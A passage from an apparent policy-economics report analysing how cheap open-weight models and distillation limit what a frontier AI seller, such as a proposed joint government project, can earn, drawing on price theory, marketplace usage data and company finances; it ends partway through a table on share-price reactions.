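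Suppose Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens. A busy host can offer the same model for $8 and make a good profit, and another can then offer it for $4. Moonshot has to lower its price too or lose customers, and the price settles a little above the cost of the busiest and most efficient host. A ministry that runs the model itself may well pay more than this, because its chips will sit idle at night.

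In practice the price has fallen less than the example suggests. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that when the K3 weights came out in July, seven hosts offered the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and most charged the same $3 and $15 as Moonshot. Willison also explains that under the licence, a hosting business whose group had revenue above $20 million over 12 months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. Moonshot can presumably ask for a share of the income, which limits how far hosts can cut the price. Muse Spark Open also comes with commercial restrictions, though Meta says many developers can use it for free.

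Scarce chips can also keep prices up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and a host with more customers than it can serve has little reason to cut its price. Publishing a model's weights removes profit margin but doesn't lower the cost of running it, since an open model needs as much computing as a closed one of similar size, as Solvimon points out.

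### Who pays for free models

All of this depends on companies continuing to spend large sums on models they give away. Interconnects argues that very few have a financial reason to do so, and that most act out of "hope, principle, or generosity". It names Nvidia as the exception, because Nvidia sells more chips when more people build on open models. Influence is another motive, since one good release can win a young company users and investors without a sales force.

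Moonshot also earns money by selling API access and subscriptions at $19 to $199 a month. Interconnects notes that such plans sell well because most people would rather pay for a convenient service than run a huge model themselves. Investors cover the rest of Moonshot's costs for now. Forkast describes substantial backing from the Chinese technology industry and reported talks at a $30 billion valuation. If these investors wanted profits, stricter licences would be an obvious first step. Moonshot has already tightened its terms since the 2025 K2 licence, which asked large commercial users only to display the model's name.

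Meta has changed its mind about open weights twice in a year. In April it released Muse Spark, its first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. By August it had promised to publish the weights of a later version. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* suggests that Meta had noticed how much businesses wanted cheaper AI and control over their models. But Meta is keeping its stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, gave security and performance as reasons for generally not opening the most advanced technology.

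Others are holding back in smaller ways. Epoch saw signs in April that Alibaba was turning towards closed releases, although Baidu had gone the other way after DeepSeek's success. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data before publishing the weights. This lowered the model's score on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws from 90.5% to 81.0%. Few ordinary customers would miss that ability. But if more developers follow Meta and publish only their second-best models, the lag could grow by several months even if no developer falls behind technically.

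The Chinese government could also restrict supply. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Models already downloaded would therefore remain available, and the draft seems to favour further releases. But the government could refuse a licence, which would give it a legal way to stop the publication of a model it considered too useful to rivals.

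The supply of open-weight models near the frontier looks secure for the next year or two, since one well-funded developer would be enough to sustain it. It is less secure over the decade or more that a joint project might need to recover its costs. If training runs become as expensive as Forethought expects, even a follower that uses a fifth of the leader's computing power would need $200 billion.

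### What secrecy would do to the lag

A joint project could try to lengthen the lag by publishing no research and choosing its customers carefully. Secrecy about methods would probably have only a modest effect, because staff would still change jobs and talk, and rivals would still learn from the product that a new approach had worked.

Cutting off distillation might matter more. Suppose distillation now saves followers two-thirds of the computing they would otherwise need, and better methods reduce that need by two-thirds each year. Without distillation, a follower would take about a year longer to reach the same level if its computing stayed fixed, or about seven months longer if its computing doubled each year. On these assumptions, a six-month lag would grow to 13 to 18 months, long enough for the project to sell a model for some time without a close rival.

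But secrecy works only if followers have no other strong model to learn from. If European and Asian governments built a project while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept selling access to their models, Chinese developers could keep distilling those American models, and the project's secrecy would make little difference. An American-led project with a ban on outside training, like the one Forethought proposes, would have a much better chance because it would also limit the other models that followers could distill.

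Even then, the project would have to keep distillers out while selling to everyone else. Price would not deter them, because even at $40 per million tokens, the top price in the table, 100 billion tokens of output cost $4 million, a small fraction of the cost of a training run. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the American government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, expects enforcement to make distillation slower and more expensive without stopping state-backed efforts. The project could go further and sell only to vetted customers, but it would then lose many of the sales it was trying to protect.

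The most secretive option is to keep the best model entirely in-house. Followers could not distil it, and the project could use it to speed up its own research, which Epoch thinks could widen the gap within a few years. This might suit governments that want a strategic lead, but it would hurt sales, because customers can only compare the models they can buy. If the project sold last year's model and kept this year's to itself, its real lead would grow while the quality gap that customers pay for shrank.

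## How a cheap, nearly equal model limits what a frontier seller can earn

Economists can roughly estimate the value of a lead over a cheap rival using a theory of goods that differ in quality. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) describes a market in which buyers agree on which version of a product is best but differ in how much they care about quality. A buyer who values quality at θ gets a benefit worth θq from a product of quality q, and is better off by θq − p after paying the price p. For a frontier AI model, a drug company might have a θ near 1, and someone who wants help with a birthday message might have one near 0.

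### The revenue from a quality gap

Suppose that buyers' values of θ run evenly from 0 to 1, each buyer wants one unit, and the model costs nothing to run. If only one company sells AI, a buyer pays when θq is at least p, which means when θ is at least p/q. The share of people who buy is therefore 1 − p/q, and revenue per potential buyer is

p × (1 − p/q).

A higher price brings in more from each customer but drives some away. Revenue peaks at a price of q/2, where half the people buy and the seller earns q/4 per potential buyer.

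Now suppose that a free open-weight model of quality q₀ appears. Anyone can have a benefit of θq₀ for nothing, so a buyer pays for the frontier model only if θq − p is at least θq₀. The calculation is the same as before with q − q₀ in place of q. The best price is (q − q₀)/2, half the people still buy, and the seller earns

(q − q₀)/4.

If the frontier model has quality 10, a free model of quality 8 lowers the seller's best price from 5 to 1 and its revenue from 2.5 to 0.5, a loss of 80%. Half the buyers still choose the frontier model, so a project that counted only its customers would miss the loss.

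A cheap model can therefore do most of its harm to a frontier seller's earnings even if no customers switch to it. The survey *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has anchored Chinese sellers' API prices since early 2025, even for customers who never switched to DeepSeek.

The seller in Mussa and Rosen's paper makes both the cheap and expensive versions, so it can protect the price of the expensive one by making the cheap one worse. A joint project can't degrade someone else's open-weight model, and it can't earn anything from a model of quality 8 or below. If it kept its best model in-house and sold one of quality 9, its revenue would halve again, to 0.25.

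Better pricing could earn the project more, but the free model still limits the gain. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, lists ways in which OpenAI and Anthropic might earn more than the price of access, such as royalties on new drugs, payments for results and stakes in other businesses. At best, such deals would let the project charge every buyer the most that buyer would pay. With the free model available, that amount is θ(q − q₀), which averages 1 in the example. This is double the 0.5 from a single price but less than half of what a lone seller earns. A drug company that dislikes the royalty can use the open-weight model instead, unless that model can't do the job at all.

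### Why a better model is still worth building

If the project raises its quality from 10 to 11, its revenue rises from 2.5 to 2.75 when it is the only seller, and from 0.5 to 0.75 when it competes with the free model. The gain is 0.25 in both cases, so the free model lowers the project's revenue but not the extra revenue it gets from improving quality.

*Screening in Digital Monopolies* (Dall’Ara and Sartori, 2024) shows that this holds more generally when companies first invest in quality and then compete on price. The second-best quality on the market ends up free, and the leader earns V(x) − V(y), where x is the best quality, y is the second-best, and V(q) is what a lone seller with quality q could earn. With the buyers assumed here, V(q) is q/4. V(y) works like a fixed cost. It can make the business unprofitable, but it doesn't change how good a model is worth building for a company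 that goes ahead.

How long the reward lasts depends on whether the open-weight developers learn from the project's model. If they would have reached quality 8 on their own, the project's extra unit of quality keeps earning 1/4. If they learn from the project's model, for instance by distillation, the extra unit also improves the free model some months later, and the project's earnings fall back to their earlier level. If the free model always stays two units behind, the project earns 0.5 whether its own quality is 10 or 100.

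Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, argue that a better rival lowers the reward for improving a model. They estimate demand from a marketplace where software developers can easily change models. In their theory, buyers' preferences differ, for example because a model suits one company's software, and sellers rarely change prices after launch, so a better rival takes customers instead of forcing the price down. With fewer customers, the seller gains less from an improvement. This applies to any model with less than about 68% of the market, which includes every model in their data. By their formula, a rival that cuts a seller's share from 40% to 20% halves the seller's profit and reduces the reward for the next small improvement by about 40%.

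For API sales, this is probably more accurate than the simple calculation, because Zhang and colleagues fitted it to real purchases. Long government contracts may be different. In either case, the reward for improving the model falls by less than the revenue, so a project that has lost most of its income could still have a good reason to improve it.

### What a unit of quality is worth

The simple calculation assumes that value rises in proportion to quality, although nobody knows whether a model of quality 10 is worth 25% more than one of quality 8. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) makes the relation between quality and value an explicit assumption that one can vary. In the theory, each customer has a minimum quality below which AI is useless to them, so the value of an improvement depends on how many more customers' minimums the model now meets.

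They assume by default that value grows with the logarithm of quality, so each further unit of quality adds less value than the one before. Going from 8 to 10 then adds about 10% of the frontier model's value, and the seller loses 90% of its revenue to the free model instead of 80%. If value grew with the square of quality, the same step would add 36% of the frontier model's value, and the seller would lose 64% of its revenue.

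Hao and Merrill consider faster-than-proportional growth an unconventional assumption. But they find that the actual growth in training computation, about fivefold a year, would maximise profit only if value rose almost in proportion to quality. This supports the straight-line version only mildly, because their theory has a single seller and real companies may be spending too much.

A minimum quality also means that the project loses revenue by losing users rather than by cutting its price. Suppose these minimums are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and everybody pays the same price. A free model of quality 8 satisfies 80% of the customers, who all leave, while the other 20% need higher quality and keep paying the full price. Revenue again falls by 80%, but losing most of the project's users might worry its member governments more than an equal loss from a lower price.

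### When hard tasks bring in most of the money

Most organisations have some work that nearly any model can do and some that only the best models can do. Suppose a customer sends the project 95 routine queries, priced at 1 each, and 5 hard ones, priced at 50 each. The routine queries bring in 95 and the hard ones 250, for a total of 345. If the customer moves every routine query to an open-weight model, the project loses 95% of that customer's queries but only about 28% of the revenue. If chips are scarce, the project can also use the freed capacity for more hard work.

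Such a split is plausible. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens sold through the marketplace OpenRouter, suggests that customers mostly use closed models for high-value tasks and open models for large volumes of lower-value work.

But the project can charge 50 only if the cheap model fails at the hard tasks. If the cheap model could do them nearly as well, the project would have to lower its price for them too. At a price of 10, the hard queries would bring in only 50, and the project would have lost about 86% of its original revenue. The 28% loss therefore applies when the cheap model is good at routine work and useless for everything else.

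The hard share of the work could grow for several reasons:

- Frontier models may become able to do jobs that no model could do before, such as running a laboratory's experiments for a week. One such job could be worth thousands of routine queries.
- Open-weight developers may go on struggling with long tasks, where distillation seems to help less.
- Customers may save money on routine work and spend some of it on harder problems.

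It could also shrink. A task no longer counts as hard commercially once a cheap model can do it. If open-weight models learned to do 40% of the remaining hard tasks each year and no new ones appeared, the revenue from them would fall from 250 to 150 after one year and to 54 after three. Routing software may also get better at splitting up a hard job, so that the frontier model handles one difficult step and a cheap model does the rest. And a better model can't improve some work much, such as a contract summary that is already accurate and clear.

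Past price trends fit this picture. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that prices of cheap models halved about every 1.1 years and those of mid-range models about every 1.6 years, while flagship prices showed no clear trend. This difference is partly a result of how the paper defines a flagship. It counts only models that cost more than $5 per million input tokens, so a top model drops out of the group if its price falls to $5 or less.

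In Du's sample, reasoning models cost many times as much as ordinary ones in late 2024. Then DeepSeek released R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens, against $15 for OpenAI's o1, and for one quarter the typical reasoning model in the sample was cheaper than the typical ordinary one. The premium returned the next quarter. The sample is small, but it looks as though a cheap rival can eliminate the premium on a hard task and the next generation of models can restore it.

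### Switching costs, trust and liability

Real customers can't change models as freely as the buyers in the calculation. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, points out that customers mostly buy a service, and the weights are only one part of it. The seller also provides the software around the model, search tools, fast servers and promises about security and support. Over time, customers connect one supplier's product to their own systems and design access rules and tests for it.

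Suppose that changing supplier costs each buyer the equivalent of 0.5. An established seller of quality 10, whose customers would have to pay this to move to the free model, can raise its price from 1 to 1.25. It keeps about 63% of the buyers and earns 0.78 instead of 0.5. For a newcomer the same cost works the other way. If everyone already uses the free model, the newcomer has to cut its price to 0.75 to persuade people to move. It attracts about 38% of them and earns 0.28. (A frontier model that costs 0.5 more per buyer to run than the cheap one loses just as much profit.)

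By the time a joint project had something to sell, its likely customers would have spent years fitting their work around American or open-weight models. The switching costs that commentators often say protect frontier sellers would be another obstacle for a project starting without customers. Governments could reduce that obstacle by moving their own offices to the project's models first.

As tokens get cheaper, a customer with a fixed amount of work saves less by switching models. But AI agents can now do much of the programming that a switch requires, which may lower switching costs. Taboga expects these costs to slow the shift to cheap models but not to stop it.

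Trust gives the project a better chance of raising its revenue. Banks, hospitals and ministries often need to know where their data is, inspect how a system reached a decision, and hold somebody liable when it goes wrong. As Taboga notes, a file of downloaded weights offers none of this. In the calculation, such a buyer might treat the free model as having a quality of 5 instead of 8. The quality gap is then 5, and the project can earn 1.25 from each such buyer. If these buyers were a fifth of the market and the project could charge them a separate price, its average revenue per buyer would rise from 0.5 to 0.65.

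Being trustworthy wouldn't be enough on its own, however, because a European cloud company can run a Chinese open-weight model on servers in Frankfurt, sign a contract, keep the data in Germany and accept liability for failures. It can't easily promise that the weights contain no hidden behaviour. That gives the project an advantage with cautious customers, though a narrower one than it first appears, and customers outside the member countries may not see ownership by foreign governments as an advantage at all.

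### Other companies at the frontier

So far the project has had no competitor at the frontier. *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) analyzes competition between companies that choose their quality and then their prices. If two companies sell the same quality, each undercuts the other until the price falls to the cost of production. If their qualities differ, both can make money, and both earn more when the better product improves. A follower that wants profit therefore has a reason to stay some way behind, but a developer that gives its model away does not, so it may come much closer to the frontier.

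The table applies this kind of price competition to the running example. The project's model has quality 10, the free model has quality 8, and a rival company sells a closed model of quality 9.5. Running costs are still zero.

| Who else is in the market | Project's price | Share of people who buy from it | Revenue per potential buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.00 | 50% | 2.50 |
| Free model | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 |
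| Closed rival | 0.33 | 66% | 0.21 |
| Closed rival and free model | 0.31 | 62% | 0.19 |

The close rival reduces the project's revenue more than the free model does. With the rival already in the market, adding the free model cuts revenue by only about another 12%, because competition has already pushed the price down. Cheap models are therefore mainly a worry for a project with a near-monopoly at the frontier, like the one Forethought proposes. A project run by middle powers would compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from the start. If it were the seller with quality 9.5, it would earn about 0.05 per potential buyer without the free model and 0.04 with it.

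Competition is usually less intense than this in practice, because chips are scarce and customers often prefer one of two equally capable models for their own reasons. But the order of importance probably holds, so if a middle-power project sold poorly, a competitor other than open-weight models might well be the main cause.

### When lower prices lead to more use

Each buyer in the example wants one unit at any price. In practice, people use more AI when it gets cheaper, and total spending can rise even as the price falls. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. In the example, the project's revenue falls to a fifth of its original level, so a fivefold increase in sales would restore it.

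Running costs make the recovery harder than that. In the earlier example, the developer had to sell four times as much after its price fell from $10 to $4. Its revenue would be 60% higher and it would need four times as many chips, but it would have no more money left for training than before. Revenue growth alone is therefore not evidence that a project can spend more on training.

Who gets the new business also matters. If cheaper tokens mostly create more routine work, open-weight models will do most of it. Peterson cites data from the cloud platform Vercel showing that OpenAI's token volume nearly doubled in a month, while the value of those tokens at list prices rose by only about 15%. The evidence from Zhang and colleagues is more encouraging. In the marketplace they studied, total growth roughly made up for the share that a typical frontier model lost in its first year.

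Taboga compares this with open-source software. Free web servers helped to build the commercial internet, which created demand for paid databases and cloud computing. The industry as a whole grew richer, but companies whose main product had become free did badly. A joint project that sold only access to a model would depend on a product that is getting cheaper. It would have a better chance of sharing in the industry's growth if it also sold computing, secure hosting or finished services.

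A project that sells shares would need more than a few years of fast growth. Peterson calculates what OpenAI and Anthropic would have to earn to justify their spring 2026 valuations. Under his main assumptions, about three-quarters of the value comes from cash received more than ten years later. Investors in a joint project would probably have to look just as far ahead, so they would have to believe it could still charge a premium long after today's quality gap had closed.

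### A public project that charges less than it could

A government project may not want to charge the most profitable price. In the example with the free model, that price is 1. If the project charged 0.5 instead, three-quarters of the buyers would choose its model instead of half, and revenue would fall only from 0.5 to 0.375. A moderate discount would therefore reach many more people for a fairly small loss of revenue. A price of zero would reach everyone, but taxpayers would have to cover the project's entire cost.

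There is a respectable economic case for low prices. Dall'Ara and Sartori show that when copies cost nothing, society does best if everyone gets the top version. They also show that a profit-seeking monopolist invests too little in quality. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI developers, assuming competitors don't change their plans in response. Customers keep much of the benefit of a better model, so sales revenue understates what the model is worth.

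The same reasoning supports the project less strongly once a cheap model exists. If the project gave its model of quality 10 to everyone and there were no alternative, the average person would gain 5. With a free model of quality 8 already available, the average person gains only 1 more. The project's contribution therefore falls by 80%, even if revenue is ignored and only the benefit to users counts. This calculation leaves out safety and independence from foreign suppliers, so a tax-funded project would have to rely much more on them to justify its funding.

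## What customers have done with cheap models so far

Since 2025, sellers facing cheaper rivals have lost some customers and kept others at lower prices, to different extents in different parts of the market. The most detailed records come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models and can easily switch. Sellers' accounts and interviews with large companies cover far more of the spending, but in much less detail.

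### What developers buy on OpenRouter

*State of AI*, by staff at OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, covers the 13 months to November 2025. They could see the model, length and price of each request but not its text. To find out what people were doing, they relied on a classifier that sorted about 0.25% of requests by subject.

Open-weight models reached about a third of all tokens by late 2025. More than half of their use was role play and storytelling, while programming and other technical work made up over 80% of the use of Anthropic's models. This broadly fits the split between high-value and high-volume work, but programming doesn't fit neatly. *State of AI* infers a task's value from what customers paid, and programming, the largest category, cost only about the median price of $0.73 per million tokens.

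The shares changed a great deal in 2026. Taboga estimates weekly use from OpenRouter's data. The total for the four leading American laboratories (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) includes only their closed models.

| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Four US laboratories (trillions) | Everything else (trillions) | Four laboratories' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 64% |
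| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 2.88 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 44.81 | 23% |

The four laboratories had almost the same share of tokens in January 2026 as a year earlier, then lost nearly two-thirds of it in six months. Their tokens nearly tripled in those six months, but tokens from all other models grew almost sixteenfold. Some of those other models are closed models from smaller companies, but most of the tokens come from open ones. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, a post on the investor Tomasz Tunguz's blog, gives open-weight models 69.1% of tokens in a recent snapshot.

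We can't tell from this how much business the laboratories lost, because the open-weight total includes both jobs that moved from Claude to Kimi and jobs that nobody would have run at Claude's prices.

### Why OpenRouter is a small and unusual sample

Nagle and Yue estimate in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025) that OpenRouter accounts for just under 1% of the market for running language models. Their figures imply that customers spent about $180 million through it in 2025, while Anthropic alone took in $4.6 billion that year.

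OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Most are app developers and young companies, and people choose a marketplace like this partly because it makes switching models easy. Large firms more often buy directly from the AI laboratory or through a cloud company. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. OpenRouter's figures also exclude chatbot subscriptions, which are a large part of the AI business.

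These gaps probably make open-weight models look more popular than they are. OpenRouter's data also leaves out companies that download a model and run it on their own machines, which has the opposite effect. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how common running models this way is.

### Over half the text and about a third of the money

Vercel, the developer platform, also routes requests to many models. Kitson reports that open models processed 13% of the text Vercel handled in April 2026 and more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending.

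机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, gives open models' August share of tokens more exactly as 56%, up from 7% the previous December. If Anthropic took about 65% of the money, open models took at most 35%, so the average closed token cost at least twice as much as the average open one. The true ratio is higher, because other closed sellers took some of the remaining 35%.

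OpenRouter's earlier figures were more lopsided. Nagle and Yue found that closed models had 80% of the tokens and over 95% of the revenue in 2025, at about six times the price of open models. So on both platforms, sellers of closed models have kept a much larger share of the revenue than of the tokens. This resembles the earlier example of a customer who moves every routine query to a cheap model and keeps paying for the hard ones. But Vercel's customers are developers too, and a seller can keep its share of spending while cutting its prices.

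### Large companies that have switched, and many that haven't

AT&T processes about 45 billion tokens a day. According to 机器之心, it runs about 40% of its AI workloads on open models and aims for 70% within a year. Andy Markus, its chief data and AI officer, says the company moves a task to an open model when accuracy doesn't drop noticeably. AT&T also trains the open models further on its own data, and the resulting models sometimes match or beat closed ones at a particular job.

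The savings are modest for a company of AT&T's size. If moving another 30% of its tokens to cheap models saved $2 per million tokens (an invented figure), AT&T would save about $10 million a year. It evidently thinks that is worth the trouble, and if a few hundred similar customers did the same, a frontier seller would lose billions a year.

In January, the dating app Tinder expected to spend about $1 million on AI in 2026. By July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year, and it has since started sending some requests from ordinary users to open-weight models. Its chief technology officer, Vinay Kuruvila, thinks today's frontier models are good enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks. If he is right, and open-weight models match today's frontier models in six months or a year, a frontier seller will have to compete for the other 10% or persuade Tinder to attempt harder tasks.

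Companies have moved to open-weight models to protect data as well as to cut costs. Digital Realty, which runs data centres, built an internal chat system on them so that customers' data never reaches an outside frontier model. The most drastic case is the start-up Lindy, which moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, according to a report cited by Taboga.

Newsworthy companies are a biased sample, though, and people who see many companies at once are much less excited. Kulp (2026) interviewed several of them in August for *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*. Scott Likens, chief AI engineer at the consultancy PwC, said open-weight models were among clients' top three topics but he didn't see them in use at scale. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the expense platform Ramp, called the growth in business spending on them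 "marginal but meaningful", with spikes whenever a new Chinese model got attention.

In the same month, open models passed half of Vercel's tokens. The two observations can be reconciled because Ramp measures spending, and a company that moves half its tokens to a model at a fifth of the price spends little on the new model. Ramp's customers are also ordinary businesses, many of which have barely begun to use open models.

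Setting up an open-weight model also takes work. Harman Kaur, chief technology officer of the security company Tanium, told Kulp that a firm has to decide which model to use, where to host it and which jobs to start with. Tanium found that Thinking Machines' Inkling matched closed models on some tasks. The company was still unsure whether it would want to offer its customers a Chinese model. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research group, sees most interest from regulated industries that need to keep data in-house and from companies that have finished experimenting and now have a lot of traffic to pay for. A frontier seller would very much want to keep both groups as customers, and the second will grow as more companies finish experimenting.

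### What the sellers have earned

Anthropic had to disclose its finances when it sold shares to the public, so its figures are the best available. Lorica, citing the prospectus, gives revenue of $41 million in 2023, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Kitson reports that revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 45% in the third. These figures imply revenue of roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third.

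Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in dollars as well as percentages. Its quarterly revenue rose by about $6.9 billion in the second quarter and $5.2 billion in the third. Even so, its third-quarter revenue was higher than its revenue for the whole first half, during months when open models were spreading fastest on Vercel.

In early 2025, Anthropic earned about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08, and it made an operating profit of $974 million, about 8% of revenue, after the cost of training new models. A frontier seller can therefore cover its costs, including training, while near-frontier open models are available, at least for one quarter in a fast-growing market. That is much better than the simple calculation with a free model of quality 8 suggests.

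There are reasons not to extrapolate from this. Many large customers can cut their spending without waiting for a contract to end. Between 5% and 7% of Anthropic's recent revenue came from customers who turned out to be breaking its rules. Lorica points out that the first big customers were software developers, who tend to build more when building gets cheaper, whereas an insurer that processes claims faster doesn't get more claims.

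Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow". Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, so the warning is weak evidence that this will happen. The risk matters more for Anthropic than for most companies because nearly all its revenue comes from its AI tools. It has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which Kitson calculates is nearly 13 years of sales at the pace of early 2026.

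OpenAI has had a worse autumn. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its own expectations. Annualised revenue is revenue from a recent period, perhaps only a month, scaled up to a year, and OpenAI won't say how it calculates this. The figure is therefore rough and can't be compared closely with Anthropic's audited sales.

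### How much of this is due to open models

The sources behind the OpenAI story blame the two flat months at least partly on the poor reception of GPT-6.2. One early tester preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. Forlini also mentions Google's Neon model, which has been taking market share, and Anthropic's success with businesses. Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in the same week as the report, too late to have affected those months. Other open-weight models may have contributed, since customers who tire of one supplier consider all the alternatives. But most of the named causes are GPT-6.2's weakness and competition from better closed models.

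Low prices and open weights often go together, but closed sellers can also compete on price. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. They attribute the fall to new closed models from xAI, especially the fast and cheap Grok Code Fast 1.

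Demirer and colleagues also looked at the 20 days before and after several big releases. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and use of other companies' models barely changed. Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash didn't visibly take tokens from any other model and seems to have added new use. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* summarises a workshop where economists also concluded that a new model rarely takes its demand from another maker's users. However, the 20-day windows would miss any slower losses, since a company may take months to test a new model and rewrite its software.

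Open models account for most of the change in who processes tokens. Shifts in revenue among the big laboratories seem to result more from their competition with each other. The main uncertainty is how much open models have held down the prices of closed ones. OpenAI cut the price of one flagship model by 80% in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. Both companies faced open and closed rivals, and neither gave an explanation that shows how much each kind of rival contributed to its price cut.

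### How prices have fallen

The price of a given level of ability has fallen sharply. According to the research firm Morningstar, quoted by Kitson, processing the same amount of text at the same performance cost $17 at the end of 2024 and costs 50 cents now, a fall of 97%. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of 1,000 in about two years.

Du's estimated halving times for cheap and mid-range models amount to annual price falls of roughly 47% and 36%. These falls are much slower than Morningstar's figure because they track what sellers charge for their current models within a price band, while those models improve. Du used only 62 recorded prices over six years, and for cheap models the fitted curve explains less than a fifth of the variation, so these rates are approximate at best.

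The average price customers pay has moved even less. On OpenRouter in 2025, it stayed close to $1 per million input tokens and between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens, because customers kept moving to better models as the old ones got cheaper. A frontier seller can therefore keep its prices roughly steady as long as it keeps replacing its model. If it sold the same model for two years, it would have to cut the price by nearly the full 97%.

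Prices for the best models started to fall in 2026. Claude Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens in July, and its successor, Fable 5.2, cost $40 in November. That cut is small for this market, but it applies to the best model, where sellers had previously had the least reason to lower prices.

### How buyers respond to price

*State of AI* compares prices and use across models and finds that a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. This understates how much customers respond to price, because better models both cost more and attract more users. For example, Claude Sonnet 4, at $1.94 per million tokens, had more use than Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.15, presumably because customers thought it was better.

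Demirer and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing companies that host the same open-weight model, so if one host cuts its price and gains customers, quality can't be the reason. In about 32,500 daily observations, a 1% lower price brought a host about 1.1% more tokens. When the analysis ignored differences in quality by not accounting for which model each host offered, the estimate was half as large, at 0.55%.

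Even the higher figure overstates how much total AI use responds to price. When a host cuts its price, much of the use it gains comes from other hosts of the same model, and some comes from OpenRouter's software, which automatically sends requests to cheap hosts. If use across the whole market rises by less than 1% for each 1% cut in price, lower prices reduce total spending in the short run. Over several years customers may respond much more, as they find new uses and build products around them, and the growth in tokens since 2025 suggests that they do. Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan told Kitson that even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending as long as use keeps growing at its current pace.

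The estimate covers only open-weight models, because a closed model's price rarely differs between hosts. The most useful figure for a joint project would be how customers would respond if a frontier seller raised its price by half, but no one has measured this.

### The savings that customers pass up

Nagle and Yue estimated how much customers would have saved by switching from closed models to open alternatives wherever one had both a lower price and better test scores. Average prices would have fallen by more than 70%. On OpenRouter alone, customers would have saved $104–146 million in 2025, or 57–80% of their spending there. When Nagle and Yue scale this up to the whole market, their preferred estimate of the savings is $24.8 billion, within a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

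The scaling wrongly assumes that the other 99% of the market resembles OpenRouter. Public test scores also tend to overstate how good open-weight models are, so some customers who seemed to be overpaying had probably tried both models and picked the one that worked. Nagle and Yue interpret the sum as what buyers paid because of factors other than price and measured performance, such as trust, habit and the cost of switching.

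Habit seems strong among established companies. Demirer and colleagues also had records from Microsoft's Azure cloud up to June 2025, in which more than half of the firms used a single model in a given month. Most of the firms that used several gave over 90% of their work to one of them. These figures qualify the earlier finding in Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) that apps on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once. Apparently, most companies that used more than one model in mid-2025 were experimenting, and few were sending each task to the cheapest model that could do it.

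There is also some evidence that customers stay longer with the first model to offer a new ability. *State of AI* reports that about 40% of the users who took up Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 were still using it five months later, a far higher share than among users who started later. The paper suggests that these early customers had a job no earlier model could do, and built their systems around the first one that could. This is plausible, though about 60% of them had left within five months.

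It's less clear how long the habit lasts. Taboga compares the 2025 finding that closed models had 80% of OpenRouter's tokens with the four laboratories' 23% share in July 2026, and concludes that customers' loyalty isn't permanent. The two percentages cover slightly different groups of models, but that is far from enough to explain such a large difference.

### How investors reacted to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

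Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, also compares how share prices moved when two strong Chinese open-weight models came out. The table shows some of the changes over a few days around each release.

| | DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
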